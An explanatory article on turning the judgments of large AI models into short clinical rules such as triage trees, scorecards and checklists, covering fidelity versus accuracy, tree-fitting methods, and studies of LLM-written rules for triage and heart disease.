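# Distilling Frontier Model Judgments into Simple Rules for Clinical Use

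## What does it mean to distil a model's judgment into rules?

Distilling a model's judgment into rules means giving a large AI model many cases, recording its answers, and fitting a short set of explicit rules that gives the same answers. The idea comes from knowledge distillation in machine learning, where engineers train small models to copy large ones. In medicine, the rules can be short enough to print as a checklist, a table of points or a flowchart, which a nurse follows by hand instead of the hospital running the model.

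Emergency triage is one example. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) from 2025 the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki. The records listed each patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs staff had noted. The models placed every patient on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 patients need life-saving treatment at once and level 5 patients can safely wait. At best, a model chose the same level as the hospital's physicians for 61.7% of patients. On an easier task, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, had six newer models sort 50 written cases into three levels, and 89.1% of the answers matched the specialists'.

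Suppose the hospital likes one of these models but wants a single page at the triage desk that does the same job.

### Teacher, surrogate, fidelity and accuracy

The large model is the teacher. Staff at the desk instead use a surrogate, which is a simple one-page rule set, scorecard or decision tree trained to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

Fidelity measures how closely the simple model's answers match the large model's. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the average of L(B(x), E(x)) over N cases, where B(x) is the large model's answer to case x, E(x) is the simple model's answer, and L scores the match. If L is 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they differ, fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models agree. A fidelity gap is a difference in that share between two groups of patients, or between one group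 and the average.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which an answer matches the true outcome or an expert reference, regardless of the teacher model's answer. In Thessaloniki the reference was the physician's triage level, and nobody followed the patients afterwards, so the 61.7% accuracy measures agreement with doctors, not with the course of the illness.

*Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* reports 78% to 82% agreement between small decision trees, three questions deep, and the statistical models they copy, which estimate how individual heart-failure patients respond to a drug. None of these models is an LLM. It is therefore not unusual for a one-page rule to disagree with the model it copies on about one patient in five.

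### Why fidelity is not accuracy

For example, a teacher model might correctly answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs emergency care, for 90 of 100 patients. The surrogate might agree with the teacher on 90 of the 100 and disagree on the other 10. Because the question has only two possible answers, the surrogate is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer from the teacher.

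If all 10 of the surrogate's departures from the teacher fall on the teacher's 10 mistakes, the surrogate is right every time. If all 10 fall on patients the teacher judged correctly, the surrogate repeats the teacher's 10 mistakes and adds 10 of its own, for an accuracy of 80%. If the departures are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes, about nine of them replace a right answer with a wrong one and one corrects a mistake, for an accuracy of 82%.

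The general result takes two lines. Write a for the teacher's accuracy, f for fidelity, and x for the share of cases in which the teacher is right and the surrogate agrees. The surrogate is also right wherever the teacher is wrong and the surrogate disagrees, a share of 1 − a − f + x. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − a − f + 2x. Since x cannot exceed the smaller of a and f, and cannot fall below either zero or a + f − 1, the surrogate's accuracy must lie in this range:

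|a + f − 1| ≤ surrogate accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − f|

If the teacher's accuracy (a) and the rule's fidelity to the teacher (f) are both 0.90, the rule's accuracy can be anywhere from 0.80 to 1.00. Fidelity determines the rule's accuracy only at the extremes. For example, a perfect copy has exactly the teacher's accuracy because it makes the same mistakes.

On a five-level scale, the surrogate can disagree with a wrong answer from the model and still be wrong. The upper limit stays the same, but the lower limit becomes a + f − 1, or zero if that is negative. So if the Thessaloniki hospital built a surrogate of a model that matches its physicians 61.7% of the time (a), and the surrogate reached a fidelity of 80% (f), the surrogate could match the physicians from 41.7% to 81.7% of the time. Finding the actual rate would require comparing it with the physicians directly.

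Surrogates sometimes outperform their teachers. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) trained a decision tree on answers from GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 LLM, about how to rescue stuck warehouse robots. On 20 test layouts, the LLM alone ended 16.3 correctly, averaged over three runs, and the tree ended 18.3. Training had discarded copied rules that didn't help in simulated replays, so the tree could avoid some of the LLM's recurring mistakes. These figures measure task success, which is a kind of accuracy, rather than the tree's fidelity to the LLM.

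Retained accuracy and agreement with the original model are different measures that are easy to confuse. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) copied six large networks built for tables of data (not LLMs) into lighter models on 19 health datasets. The copies retained roughly 90% or more of the originals' AUROC, which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). That percentage is the copy's AUROC divided by the original's, and two models with the same AUROC can still disagree about many patients.

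*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open LLMs as stand-ins for closed ones, found that models that make the same predictions don't necessarily rely on the same inputs. A surrogate that matches the teacher's answers but relies on different inputs may give different answers when the mix of patients changes.

### Four forms of rule

A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. The ESI is itself a tree, written by people. In the version set out in the ESI Triage Research Team's *Appendix B. ESI Triage Algorithm, v. 4* (2004), it runs roughly as follows:

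> A patient who needs a life-saving intervention now is level 1. One who doesn't, but is high-risk, confused or in severe distress, is level 2. Any other patient is level 5 if they need no resources, such as tests, level 4 if they need one, and level 3 if they need several. A patient who needs several should be considered for level 2 if their vital signs are in the danger zone.

An ordered rule list runs from top to bottom, and the first line that fits the patient decides. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, produced one for the risk of stroke in the year after a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of heart rhythm. Shortened, it reads:

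The rules are checked in order, and the first one that fits a patient gives the risk. It is 58.9% for patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side, otherwise 47.8% for those with an earlier cerebrovascular disorder, and otherwise 23.8% for those with an earlier mini-stroke. Two more conditions follow, each with a risk of about 16%. For everyone else, the risk is 4.6% up to age 70 and 8.7% above that.

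A weighted scorecard adds up points, and some items count for more than others. Doctors have long used the CHADS₂ score for the same stroke risk:

> Heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over, and diabetes each add one point. An earlier stroke, mini-stroke or blood clot adds two points. A higher total means a higher risk.

An N-of-M checklist has M yes-or-no items worth one point each, and raises a flag when at least N are met. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, give a 2-of-4 checklist for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, based largely on FEV₁, the volume of air a patient can force out in one second:

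> A patient scores one point for each of the following: FEV₁ has fallen 15% or more from its five-year best; FEV₁ is at most 50% of the predicted value; FEV₁ is at most 30% of the predicted value; the patient has had long courses of intravenous antibiotics. A patient with two or more points is classed as high risk.

A rule that gives every item equal points can still give one measurement more weight than others. Anyone whose FEV₁ is at most 30% of the predicted value also meets the 50% item, so that measurement alone is enough to raise the flag.

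The forms overlap. Letham and colleagues point out that any tree can be written as a list and that any list is a one-sided tree. In practice, the forms differ in how much work it takes a tired person to use them. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues argue that deep trees and uneven weights overload staff at the bedside, which is why widely used guidelines tend to be short checklists. The ESI is a possible counterexample because it is a tree that emergency departments use, but it has only four decision points, and the objection is to deep nesting.

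### Three origins

Authors use the word "distil" loosely for three different procedures. The resulting rules look alike, so a reader cannot tell from a printed rule which procedure produced it.

One is imitation, which is what the hospital in the example wants. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, come closest to it. They invented 20,000 patients by drawing values for 20 risk factors at random, and asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten times each for every patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Then they fitted a weighted sum to each model's answers. The formulas accounted for 68% to 88% of the variation in those answers, which is the equivalent of fidelity when the answers are numbers.

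The researchers measured the formulas' accuracy separately, on 357,113 volunteers in the UK Biobank health study. The formulas scored between 0.732 and 0.740 on the concordance index, a measure similar to AUROC for events over time. A standard American risk calculator, the Pooled Cohort Equations, scored about 0.726. This was external validation, meaning a test of a finished rule on people from a place or period not used to build it. The teacher LLMs date from 2023 and 2024. The formulas were compared with established calculators, not with the LLMs, so it is unclear how much accuracy was lost or gained by copying the LLMs' judgments.

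Model-written rules are drafted by a language model from its own knowledge, from texts or from summaries of data, and are not fitted to its answers case by case. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, have an LLM write a small program of clinical rules and then revise it in response to the program's errors. Similarly, an LLM proposed candidate items for the cystic fibrosis checklist, and a statistical filter kept those that patient data supported.

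*From Prompts to Trees* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as distilling an LLM's knowledge into a decision tree, but the method belongs mostly in this group. The LLM sees the variable names and writes simple rules, which an algorithm arranges into a tree using a handful of labelled cases. The step closest to imitation comes last, when the LLM reviews each finished path and can overrule the label at its end. All three papers report accuracy, meaning how well the rules predict labels or outcomes.

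Rules can also be learned directly from patient outcomes, without a teacher model, in which case fidelity doesn't apply. Letham and colleagues learned their stroke list from the records of 12,586 patients, of whom 1,786 had a stroke within the year. The list reached an AUROC of 0.756, compared with 0.721 for CHADS₂.

In a hybrid approach, an LLM writes the rules but other models are the teachers. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), an LLM wrote formulas that imitate clinical prediction models. The formulas matched the models very closely, with a mean R² of 0.976 (1.0 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.959 for a human analyst's. But they were too long to use at the bedside, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's.

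### Why a hospital might want rules

Audit is the reason that authors give most often. A reviewer can read a rule line by line and object to a line. When Han and colleagues fitted a formula to the LLMs' estimates of kidney function, it showed that GPT-4 gave Black patients values 15.3% higher than white patients with the same age, sex and blood test, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them values 22.7% higher. Medical societies have abandoned that adjustment because it can hide kidney disease. A reader of single answers could easily have missed it. (There are legal reasons for wanting readable rules as well, which come up later with the regulators.)

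Computing demands and privacy are also reasons to use rules. Han and colleagues' formulas ran 900 to 2,100 times faster than calls to the LLMs. Tanna and colleagues note that many hospital systems have no graphics processors, are on networks cut off from the internet, or face restrictions on where patient data may go. Once a rule exists, it can be applied without the teacher model. A short checklist doesn't even need a computer, which is useful during a power cut or in an ambulance.

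A written rule also gives the same patient the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong. By contrast, when Cai and colleagues put each urology case to each model three times, in fresh conversations, all three answers agreed in 78% to 96% of the cases, depending on the model.

Inconsistent answers from the teacher model also limit fidelity. The least consistent model gave mixed answers on 11 of the 50 cases, and a fixed rule can match at most two of the three answers in each of those cases. Even the best possible rule would therefore match at most 139 of the model's 150 answers, or 92.7%.

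### Safety-relevant behaviour

Some of what a teacher does matters far more than its share of the cases suggests. Safety-relevant behaviour is behaviour whose loss can cause serious harm:

- catching emergencies
- respecting contraindications, the conditions that make a treatment dangerous for a particular patient
- telling a patient who goes home which changes should bring them back
- handing uncertain cases to a person

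Failing at the first of these is called under-triage, which means giving a patient a lower urgency than the condition requires. The *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition*, from the American emergency nurses' association (ENA), warns that old and very young patients are at higher risk of it. High overall fidelity can hide under-triage. If 2% of patients are in immediate danger and a surrogate sends them all to the waiting room, it can still agree with its teacher 98% of the time.

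It is just as easy to write a rule that fails in the opposite way. Cai and colleagues observe that a rule of "always go to the emergency department" would miss none of their emergencies and score 50%, but it would also send every other patient there. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that such over-triage diverts scarce staff and worsens crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

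Deferral means passing an uncertain case to a clinician or to the larger model instead of deciding it. In Thessaloniki, the triage physicians consulted a senior colleague when they were unsure. A one-page rule includes deferral only if someone writes it in. The robot tree of Ceder and colleagues passed unfamiliar situations to the LLM while the two were connected. When the tree ran alone, it responded to those situations with an instruction to carry on.

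Past records can only partly show whether a surrogate keeps these behaviours on real patients. Before the tool can affect anyone's care, hospitals can test it further in a silent trial, running it on live cases without showing its output to staff.

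## How is a set of rules trained to imitate a large model?

Suppose the hospital in the triage example has chosen its LLM and wants a one-page rule that answers a single question the way the LLM does: does this patient need urgent care? Its engineers would go through five steps:

1. Collect a few thousand past triage records. The records need no labels, because the rule will copy the teacher's answers and not the patients' outcomes.
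2. Put each record to the teacher several times, since its answers can vary, and save the most common one.
3. Choose the features, meaning the facts that the rule may use, such as age, oxygen saturation or whether the patient is confused. A nurse has to be able to check each one at the desk.
4. Fit a small tree or scorecard that predicts the teacher's answers from those features.
5. Measure fidelity on records that the engineers set aside at the start and didn't use for fitting.

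Step 4 needs no special software. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that existing programs for finding the best small tree can build a surrogate if engineers replace the true labels with the teacher's outputs. Engineers can also impose limits, such as a maximum depth or a ban on rating a patient as less urgent because their oxygen level is lower. An exhaustive search for the best tree is slow, so most of the methods below are greedy. They choose the best first split, then the best split within each of the two groups, and never revise an earlier choice. For a scorecard, the usual tool is logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight that engineers can round to whole points.

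Engineers can also grow a decision tree one answer at a time. Ceder and colleagues' tree for a robot starts with broad rules and splits a rule only when an answer from the teacher model, GPT-6 Luna, contradicts it. A rule takes effect once the teacher's answers have confirmed it in more than one episode. If the teacher's answers keep contradicting a rule, the cases it covers go back to the teacher.

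Step 5 takes more records than one might expect, because it needs enough of the rare cases. If a rule agrees with its teacher on 90% of 600 held-out records, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. But if 2% of patients are emergencies, only 12 of those records are emergencies, which is too few to measure how the rule treats them. A later section covers other small groups.

### One split, worked through

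If the teacher labels 20 of 100 training cases urgent, the best rule before any split is to label every case "not urgent". This rule agrees with the teacher on 80 cases, so its fidelity is 80%.

Now split the cases at an oxygen saturation of 92%, and give each group the answer that the teacher gave most often in it:

| Oxygen saturation | Cases | Teacher says urgent | Rule's answer | Cases in agreement |
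| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 92% | 20 | 16 | Urgent | 16 |
| 92% or above | 80 | 4 | Not urgent | 76 |

The rule now agrees with the teacher on 92 of the 100 cases, so one question has raised fidelity from 80% to 92%.

To find this split, the algorithm tries every feature and every threshold and compares the results. It usually compares them by Gini impurity, which is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group (putting the first one back) got different answers from the teacher. If the teacher calls a share p of the group urgent, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)². The calculation goes:

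- All 100 cases: 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32
- Below 92%: 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32
- 92% or above: 1 − 0.05² − 0.95² = 0.095
- Average after the split, weighted by group size: 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.095 = 0.14

Splits are not chosen by how much they raise fidelity, because a useful first question may not raise it at all. Suppose a split on age puts 18 of the urgent cases among 50 older patients and the other 2 among 50 younger ones. Most patients in both groups are non-urgent, so the rule would still classify everyone as "not urgent" and fidelity would stay at 80%. But impurity would fall to 0.27, and a second question asked only of the older patients might then separate the urgent ones.

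Fidelity can also be measured at each end point, or leaf, of the tree. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for questioning decision trees, uses it as the confidence in an answer. Here it is 80% for low-oxygen patients and 95% for the rest. Each leaf contains four disagreements with the teacher. Gini impurity treats the two kinds of disagreement alike, but they are very different clinically. The four patients in the low-oxygen leaf would be rushed through unnecessarily, according to the teacher. The four in the other leaf are a fifth of all the patients the teacher labels urgent, and under the rule they would be sent to the waiting room. To account for this difference, engineers can give urgent cases more weight during fitting.

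### Why ask the teacher about invented patients?

Every split leaves fewer cases for the next one. In the example, the low-oxygen group has only 20 cases, and a second split would have to find a pattern in the four that the teacher didn't call urgent. With ordinary patient data, the engineers would have to stop there or collect more, but a teacher can label as many new cases as they care to invent.

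*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from a neural network's answers and generates extra cases wherever a branch has too few. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) developed the idea by drawing the extra cases from a statistical model of the real ones.

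Both methods invent only cases that would reach the branch in question, so every patient invented for the low-oxygen group would have a saturation below 92%. TREPAN bases each split on at least 1,000 cases, real and invented. On heart-disease records from only 303 patients, its trees reached 94.1% fidelity to small neural networks. The smallest dataset that Bastani and colleagues tried covered 97 men with prostate cancer, and the teacher was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They measured agreement with the teacher by the F₁ score, which counts both misses and false alarms and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Their tree scored 0.900, and a standard tree algorithm scored 0.818.

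TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can invent patients with combinations of values that never occur in real ones. Bastani and colleagues first sort the real cases into overlapping clusters and draw from those, which preserves some of the links between features. Inventing cases can be harder when the teacher is an LLM, because its input is often written text. A row of invented numbers is easy to turn into a sentence, but a believable triage note is much harder to invent. Whatever data the engineers use for fitting, they should measure fidelity on real records, because agreement on invented patients is weak evidence of agreement on real ones.

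### Two runs can give two different trees

Because the invented cases are random, running the same method again on the same teacher can produce a different tree. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one random forest that predicted diabetes risk and compared them node by node. With 2,000 sampled cases per split, on average 52% of corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold. With 20,000, the average was 67%. For an older method they tested, the averages were 22% and 25%.

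Even if all ten trees have the same fidelity, a hospital that reads the tree to learn what the teacher's answers depend on could get a different explanation from each run.

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, explain that the first split determines which cases reach the second, so a small shift in the first threshold changes the data for every split below it. By the third or fourth level, the tree may be splitting on a different feature.

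Lu and Lee's remedy is to choose each split by repetition. At each node, the method draws a fresh batch of invented cases, has the teacher label them, and finds the best single split. It repeats this about 100 times, keeps the feature chosen most often, with its most common threshold, and moves down to the next node. Lu and Lee prove that the chosen split converges to the best one as the number of invented cases grows, provided there is a single best split and the cases are spread evenly over the possible values. In a simulation with nine splits, eight used the same feature in every repetition and the ninth used the same feature in 97% of them.

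They also tried it on 481 patients admitted to hospital with heart attacks. The teacher was a random survival forest, which predicts how long patients live. The first question in the resulting tree was whether the patient was in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can't pump enough blood, and the second was whether the patient was younger than about 67. The tree and the forest were equally accurate, each with a concordance index of 0.797, compared with 0.766 for a standard survival regression, but the index doesn't measure how closely the tree's predictions match the forest's.

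The method builds only the top of the tree carefully. An ordinary algorithm grows the subtrees below it, which keep the predictions close to the teacher's but are too large for a one-page rule. Lu and Lee recommend evenly spread cases only for problems with fewer than about 20 continuous variables.

Cost is the bigger obstacle when the teacher is an LLM. A random forest can label millions of cases for almost nothing. Han and colleagues invented 20,000 patients for their cardiovascular formulas, and drawing a new set of that size 100 times would take two million LLM answers for a single split. Engineers could instead refit the tree on random subsets of the answers they have already saved. This adds no information about the teacher, but it is cheap and shows which splits to distrust.

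### Trees from a handful of labelled cases

These methods assume that the hospital can query the teacher on thousands of cases. The method of Qiu and colleagues needs far fewer cases. The open LLM Qwen2.5-72B uses the variable names to write at least ten one-line rules, such as "age is 20 or over", and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 10. An algorithm then arranges the rules into a tree three or four levels deep, starting with the highest-scoring rules and using Gini impurity on a few labelled cases to decide where each rule goes. In a final review, the LLM changes an answer only if it is more than 70% confident in a different one.

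The researchers chose single rules because LLMs wrote them more reliably than whole chains of reasoning. The LLMs rely heavily on the variable names. When the researchers hid the names and the task description, the accuracy of LLMs on the same kind of data fell substantially.

With two labelled examples per class, the trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight public datasets, and the best of 13 rival methods averaged 70.1%. The results on the medical datasets were mixed:

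- On diabetes, the tree scored 76.4% and the best rival 72.9%.
- On breast cancer, it scored 61.7% and the best rival 60.7%.
- On glioma, a type of brain tumour, it tied with plain logistic regression at 76.0%.

Each test set had only 100 cases, so the one-point lead on breast cancer means little. The tree's advantage also shrinks with more labelled examples. On a dataset of nursery-school applications, the tree beat the best competing method by 76.2% to 53.9% with three labelled examples, but with 48, logistic regression was ahead by 85.5% to 84.0%.

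The LLM's final review raised accuracy on the diabetes data by 8%. None of these figures measures fidelity, so a hospital that wanted a tree that imitates Qwen would still have to measure how often the two agree. Qiu and colleagues also warn that the trees inherit the LLM's biases and may fail on subjects it knows little about.

### Something has to read the note

A decision tree can split on oxygen saturation because the triage record stores it as a number. But much of what an LLM responds to in the record is free text, such as "looks grey" or "wife says he isn't himself". A person or a program has to turn this text into features before a rule can use it.

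The simplest way is to check a text for particular words. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this as a baseline in *J-Miner* and found that it works poorly. Across six yes-or-no tasks, scorecards based on the presence of 16 words agreed with their teachers 71.7% of the time on average. Always giving the teacher's more common answer would score between 50% and 57%, depending on the task.

J-Miner takes its features from inside the teacher instead. An LLM turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. J-Miner translates the numbers from the later layers into the words they most resemble, and records which words appear anywhere in the message. It ranks the words by how much their frequency differs between messages the teacher labels "yes" and those it labels "no". Then it keeps the top few as features and fits a scorecard to the teacher's answers.

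The teachers are small. The main ones are versions of Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, each trained for one task, and the largest Qwen model in the study has 4 billion. None of the tasks is medical. The table gives fidelity on held-out messages, along with the number of the teacher's mistakes that the 16-feature scorecard repeated:

| Task | Fidelity, 1 feature | Fidelity, 16 features | Teacher's errors repeated |
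| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam texts | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3 of 6 |
| Formal or informal | 83.3% | 95.3% | 24 of 31 |
| Toxic comments | 77.8% | 90.5% | 62 of 87 |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 89.5% | 21 of 33 |
| Sentiment of short posts | 69.8% | 84.3% | 39 of 57 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 58.3% | 75.0% | 37 of 67 |
| Average or total | 76.7% | 88.8% | 186 of 281 |

The variation in fidelity between tasks is probably the most useful result for a hospital. One feature is enough to copy a spam filter, whereas 16 features still miss a quarter of the teacher's answers about sarcasm. Using 64 features raised fidelity on sarcasm only to 82.8%. Logical rules with at most five conditions, which are closer to what a person could use, averaged 86% over the six tasks but only 69.3% on sarcasm. It is not yet known whether triage notes are more like spam or sarcasm. Fidelity didn't consistently rise or fall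 with the size of the teacher, but the range of sizes was too narrow to say much about frontier models.

The scorecards repeated 66.2% of the teachers' errors and corrected the other 95, but they also got wrong about 300 messages that the teachers had got right. Average accuracy was 92.0% for the teachers and 86.3% for the scorecards. Copying the teachers' answers explains little of the repeated errors, because when the researchers kept the same features but fitted the weights to the correct labels, the scorecards still repeated 63.7% of them. Distill-and-Compare, a method from criminal justice described later, similarly pairs a copy with a model of real outcomes.

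The features in a J-Miner rule, such as "bad", "worse" and "amazing", are labels for activity inside the model, so a person can't apply the rule by hand as its wording suggests. When a feature was active, the message contained the word only about 10% of the time. For example, "amazing" was active for the message "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". When only the cases where the word was present were counted, fidelity fell to 63.3%, below that of the simple word search.

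To run the rules without the teacher, the researchers trained a much smaller language model to read the message and predict which features would be active. Fidelity rose to between 91.1% and 93.3%, depending on the training, but the stated reasons matched the teacher's internal activity poorly. The small model got all 16 features right for fewer than one message in five, and its mistakes tended to push the score towards the teacher's verdict.

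J-Miner also needs access to the teacher's internal numbers, which the companies behind closed models such as GPT and Claude don't provide to customers.

### Letting a language model answer the questions

Another option is to write the features as plain questions and have a language model answer them. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) tested this on ShARC, a collection of written rules paired with people's circumstances. One rule states that people new to tax credits must order a claim form, and the task is to decide whether it applies to a given person. The possible answers are yes, no, irrelevant, and more information needed.

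An LLM first wrote 12 general questions, such as whether the scenario confirms a condition that the rule requires. A second model, JEV, answered them for 5,243 cases with yes, no or unknown. An algorithm then built a decision tree from JEV's answers and the correct decisions. The tree isn't strictly a surrogate of JEV because it learned from the correct decisions rather than JEV's verdicts, and the results measure its accuracy rather than its agreement with JEV.

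After the LLM added one more round of questions aimed at the tree's mistakes, the tree got 67.7% of 8,276 test cases right, using about three questions per case. JEV got 68.2% when asked for the decision directly. Breaking the decision into readable steps therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points here, although neither figure is high.

Allowing "unknown" as an answer was important. All 502 test cases in the "irrelevant" class went down the "unknown" branch of the first question. A triage rule could also use an "unknown" answer to distinguish a note that doesn't mention chest pain from one that says the patient has none.

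Reading the tree also showed that a reviewer could delete two of its questions without changing any decision, because each led to the same decision whatever the answer. JEV had answered these questions for 1,786 of the test cases. The algorithm kept them because they made the groups slightly purer, which is a drawback of choosing splits by impurity.

Splitting one question into two can help or hurt, depending on which errors matter. In a separate test on 65 Chinese shopping listings, JEV had to find claims that a product makes people taller, exempting products about children's growth. Using a single question produced 24 false alarms and no misses, while asking about the exemption separately produced 5 false alarms and 3 misses out of 18. In medicine, where an exemption might be a contraindication, the 3 misses could easily outweigh the 19 false alarms avoided.

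### When the teacher changes

The most important SemTree result for a hospital is about replacing the model that answers the tree's questions. Accuracy was 47.9% when JEV answered the questions in an earlier tree built on a different model's answers. A new tree built on JEV's own answers scored 64.4%, even before the extra round of questions.

The two models interpreted the questions differently. On one question, for the same 5,243 cases, the earlier model answered yes 199 times, no 5,044 times and unknown never. JEV answered yes 2,156 times, no 1,843 times and unknown 1,244 times. The old tree was trained on the earlier model's answers, so JEV's answers sent cases down the wrong branches. The old tree also drew on a pool of 20 questions and the new one on 12, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 16.5 points.

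If a hospital uses an LLM to read the notes for a rule, a vendor update may change the LLM's answers and break the rule, even if nobody has changed the rule itself. An update would probably change the answers less than a switch to another model, but the hospital can't know without testing. An update can't break a rule that runs on paper, but the rule will still copy the old version of the teacher, and its fidelity to the new version is unknown.

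In both cases, the engineers should record the exact version of the model and keep the held-out records and the saved answers. Before anyone relies on a new version, they should run it on those records. If its answers differ from the saved ones, they can refit the rule from step 2.

The reader who answers a rule's questions can change even without an update. Suppose engineers fit a rule using an LLM's answers to "is the patient in severe distress?", and nurses then answer that question at the desk. If the nurses say yes half as often as the LLM did, patients will go down the wrong branches, as they did in the old SemTree tree. To check for this, the hospital would need to have nurses answer the questions for some of the held-out records and measure fidelity again with their answers.

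## How do language models write clinical rules themselves?

A hospital can also ask an LLM to write the rules directly, instead of deriving them from the LLM's answers to individual cases. This is quick because the engineers don't need thousands of saved answers. Some methods also avoid sending patient records to the LLM.

Rules that an LLM writes can differ from its own judgment of a case. For example, an LLM might write a rule that an oxygen saturation below 92% is urgent, but also call a grey-looking patient at 93% urgent when given that patient's record. The studies below measured the rules' accuracy against patients' outcomes or the work of experts. None measured fidelity, which is how closely the rules match the LLM's own judgments, so even a very accurate rule set might decide many cases differently from the LLM that wrote it.

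### Asking for the rules in one go

The simplest method is to describe the task in a prompt and use whatever rules the model returns. In *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), from Deakin University and the Melbourne health service Alfred Health, tested this method on a triage system for COVID-19 patients. Clinicians had helped to build the system during the pandemic. Patients reported their symptoms and vital signs several times a day, and 41 hand-written rules rated each report red, amber, green or, if data were missing, uncertain. Amber was the default.

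The hand-written rules were also the reference standard. The researchers ran each LLM's rules on data from 109 patients and counted how often the resulting ratings matched the 3,277 ratings from the hand-written rules. The results therefore measure agreement with experts, not patients' outcomes.

In the first round, the prompts didn't list the variables the hospital collected, and many of the resulting rules concerned masks, curfews and the size of gatherings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer when the prompt included a sample rule set from another field, fraud detection. Even then, only 6 of their 20 rule sets used variables comparable to the hospital's, and those 6 matched its ratings between 1.7% and 26.4% of the time.

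For the second round, the researchers listed the variables and tried eight LLMs with six styles of prompt, ten times each. The table gives the average agreement for each LLM's worst and best prompt, and the median number of rules in its rule sets:

| LLM | Agreement, worst prompt | Agreement, best prompt | Median number of rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.4% | 65.7% | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 43.2% | 53.2% | 4 |
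| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 58.2% | 4 |
| Gemini | 31.6% | 70.7% | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.9% | 66.6% | 7 |
| o1-mini | 44.7% | 62.9% | 9 |
| Grok-4 | 36.3% | 81.7% | 6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 53.4% | 70.9% | 27 |

Grok-4 did best when the researchers asked it first for a clinical protocol, then for monitoring rules based on it, and finally for code. Larger rule sets weren't necessarily better. Claude 4 Sonnet typically wrote more than four times as many rules as Grok-4, but its best average was about 11 points lower.

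Scores also varied widely between runs, so a hospital that asked a model only once could have received its best or its worst rule set. With one style of prompt, GPT-3.5's ten rule sets scored from 15.2% to 86.4%, even with its randomness set to zero. With another style, Claude 4 Sonnet's scored from 2.3% to 85.3%.

When the researchers read a sample of the rule sets, they found three kinds of logical error:

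- Some rule sets changed a correct amber rating to red, which is over-triage by the hospital's standard.
- Some never rated a report as uncertain, even when data were missing. This removes a simple form of deferral, because the rating alerted nurses to an incomplete report.
- Some used uncertain as the default instead of amber.

The last of these is partly due to the prompts. A default is a policy choice, and an LLM can't infer a hospital's policy from a list of variables. The researchers suggest stating the default in the prompt and defining "uncertain" explicitly. It would also help to know how many red reports the rules rated amber or green, since an overall agreement rate can hide under-triage.

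### Heart disease rules that may be back to front

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues gave GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 a single prompt each. The prompt contained a description of a public dataset of 303 patients, the training portion of the data, and a request for a short list of if-then rules. The researchers coded the rules unchanged and tested them on the remaining fifth of the patients, 61 people, using the diagnoses recorded in the dataset as the reference standard.

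Claude's rules were right for 80.3% of the patients and GPT-4o's for 70.5%. Six ordinary statistical methods, from logistic regression to a random forest, scored between 86.9% and 90.2%. There were so few patients that the gap between Claude's rules and the best of these methods was only six people.

The published error rates imply the following counts:

| Rules written by | Correct, of 61 | "Disease" cases missed, of 33 | False alarms, of 28 |
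| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 13 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 3 | 9 |

The dataset's labels seem to have been the wrong way round. Both rule sets give "no disease" for patients with a large ST depression, a change in the heart's electrical trace that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood. GPT-4o's rules also give "no disease" for some patients who get chest pain during exercise. If the labels were correct, GPT-4o's rules would be the more dangerous, because they would miss 13 people with heart disease.

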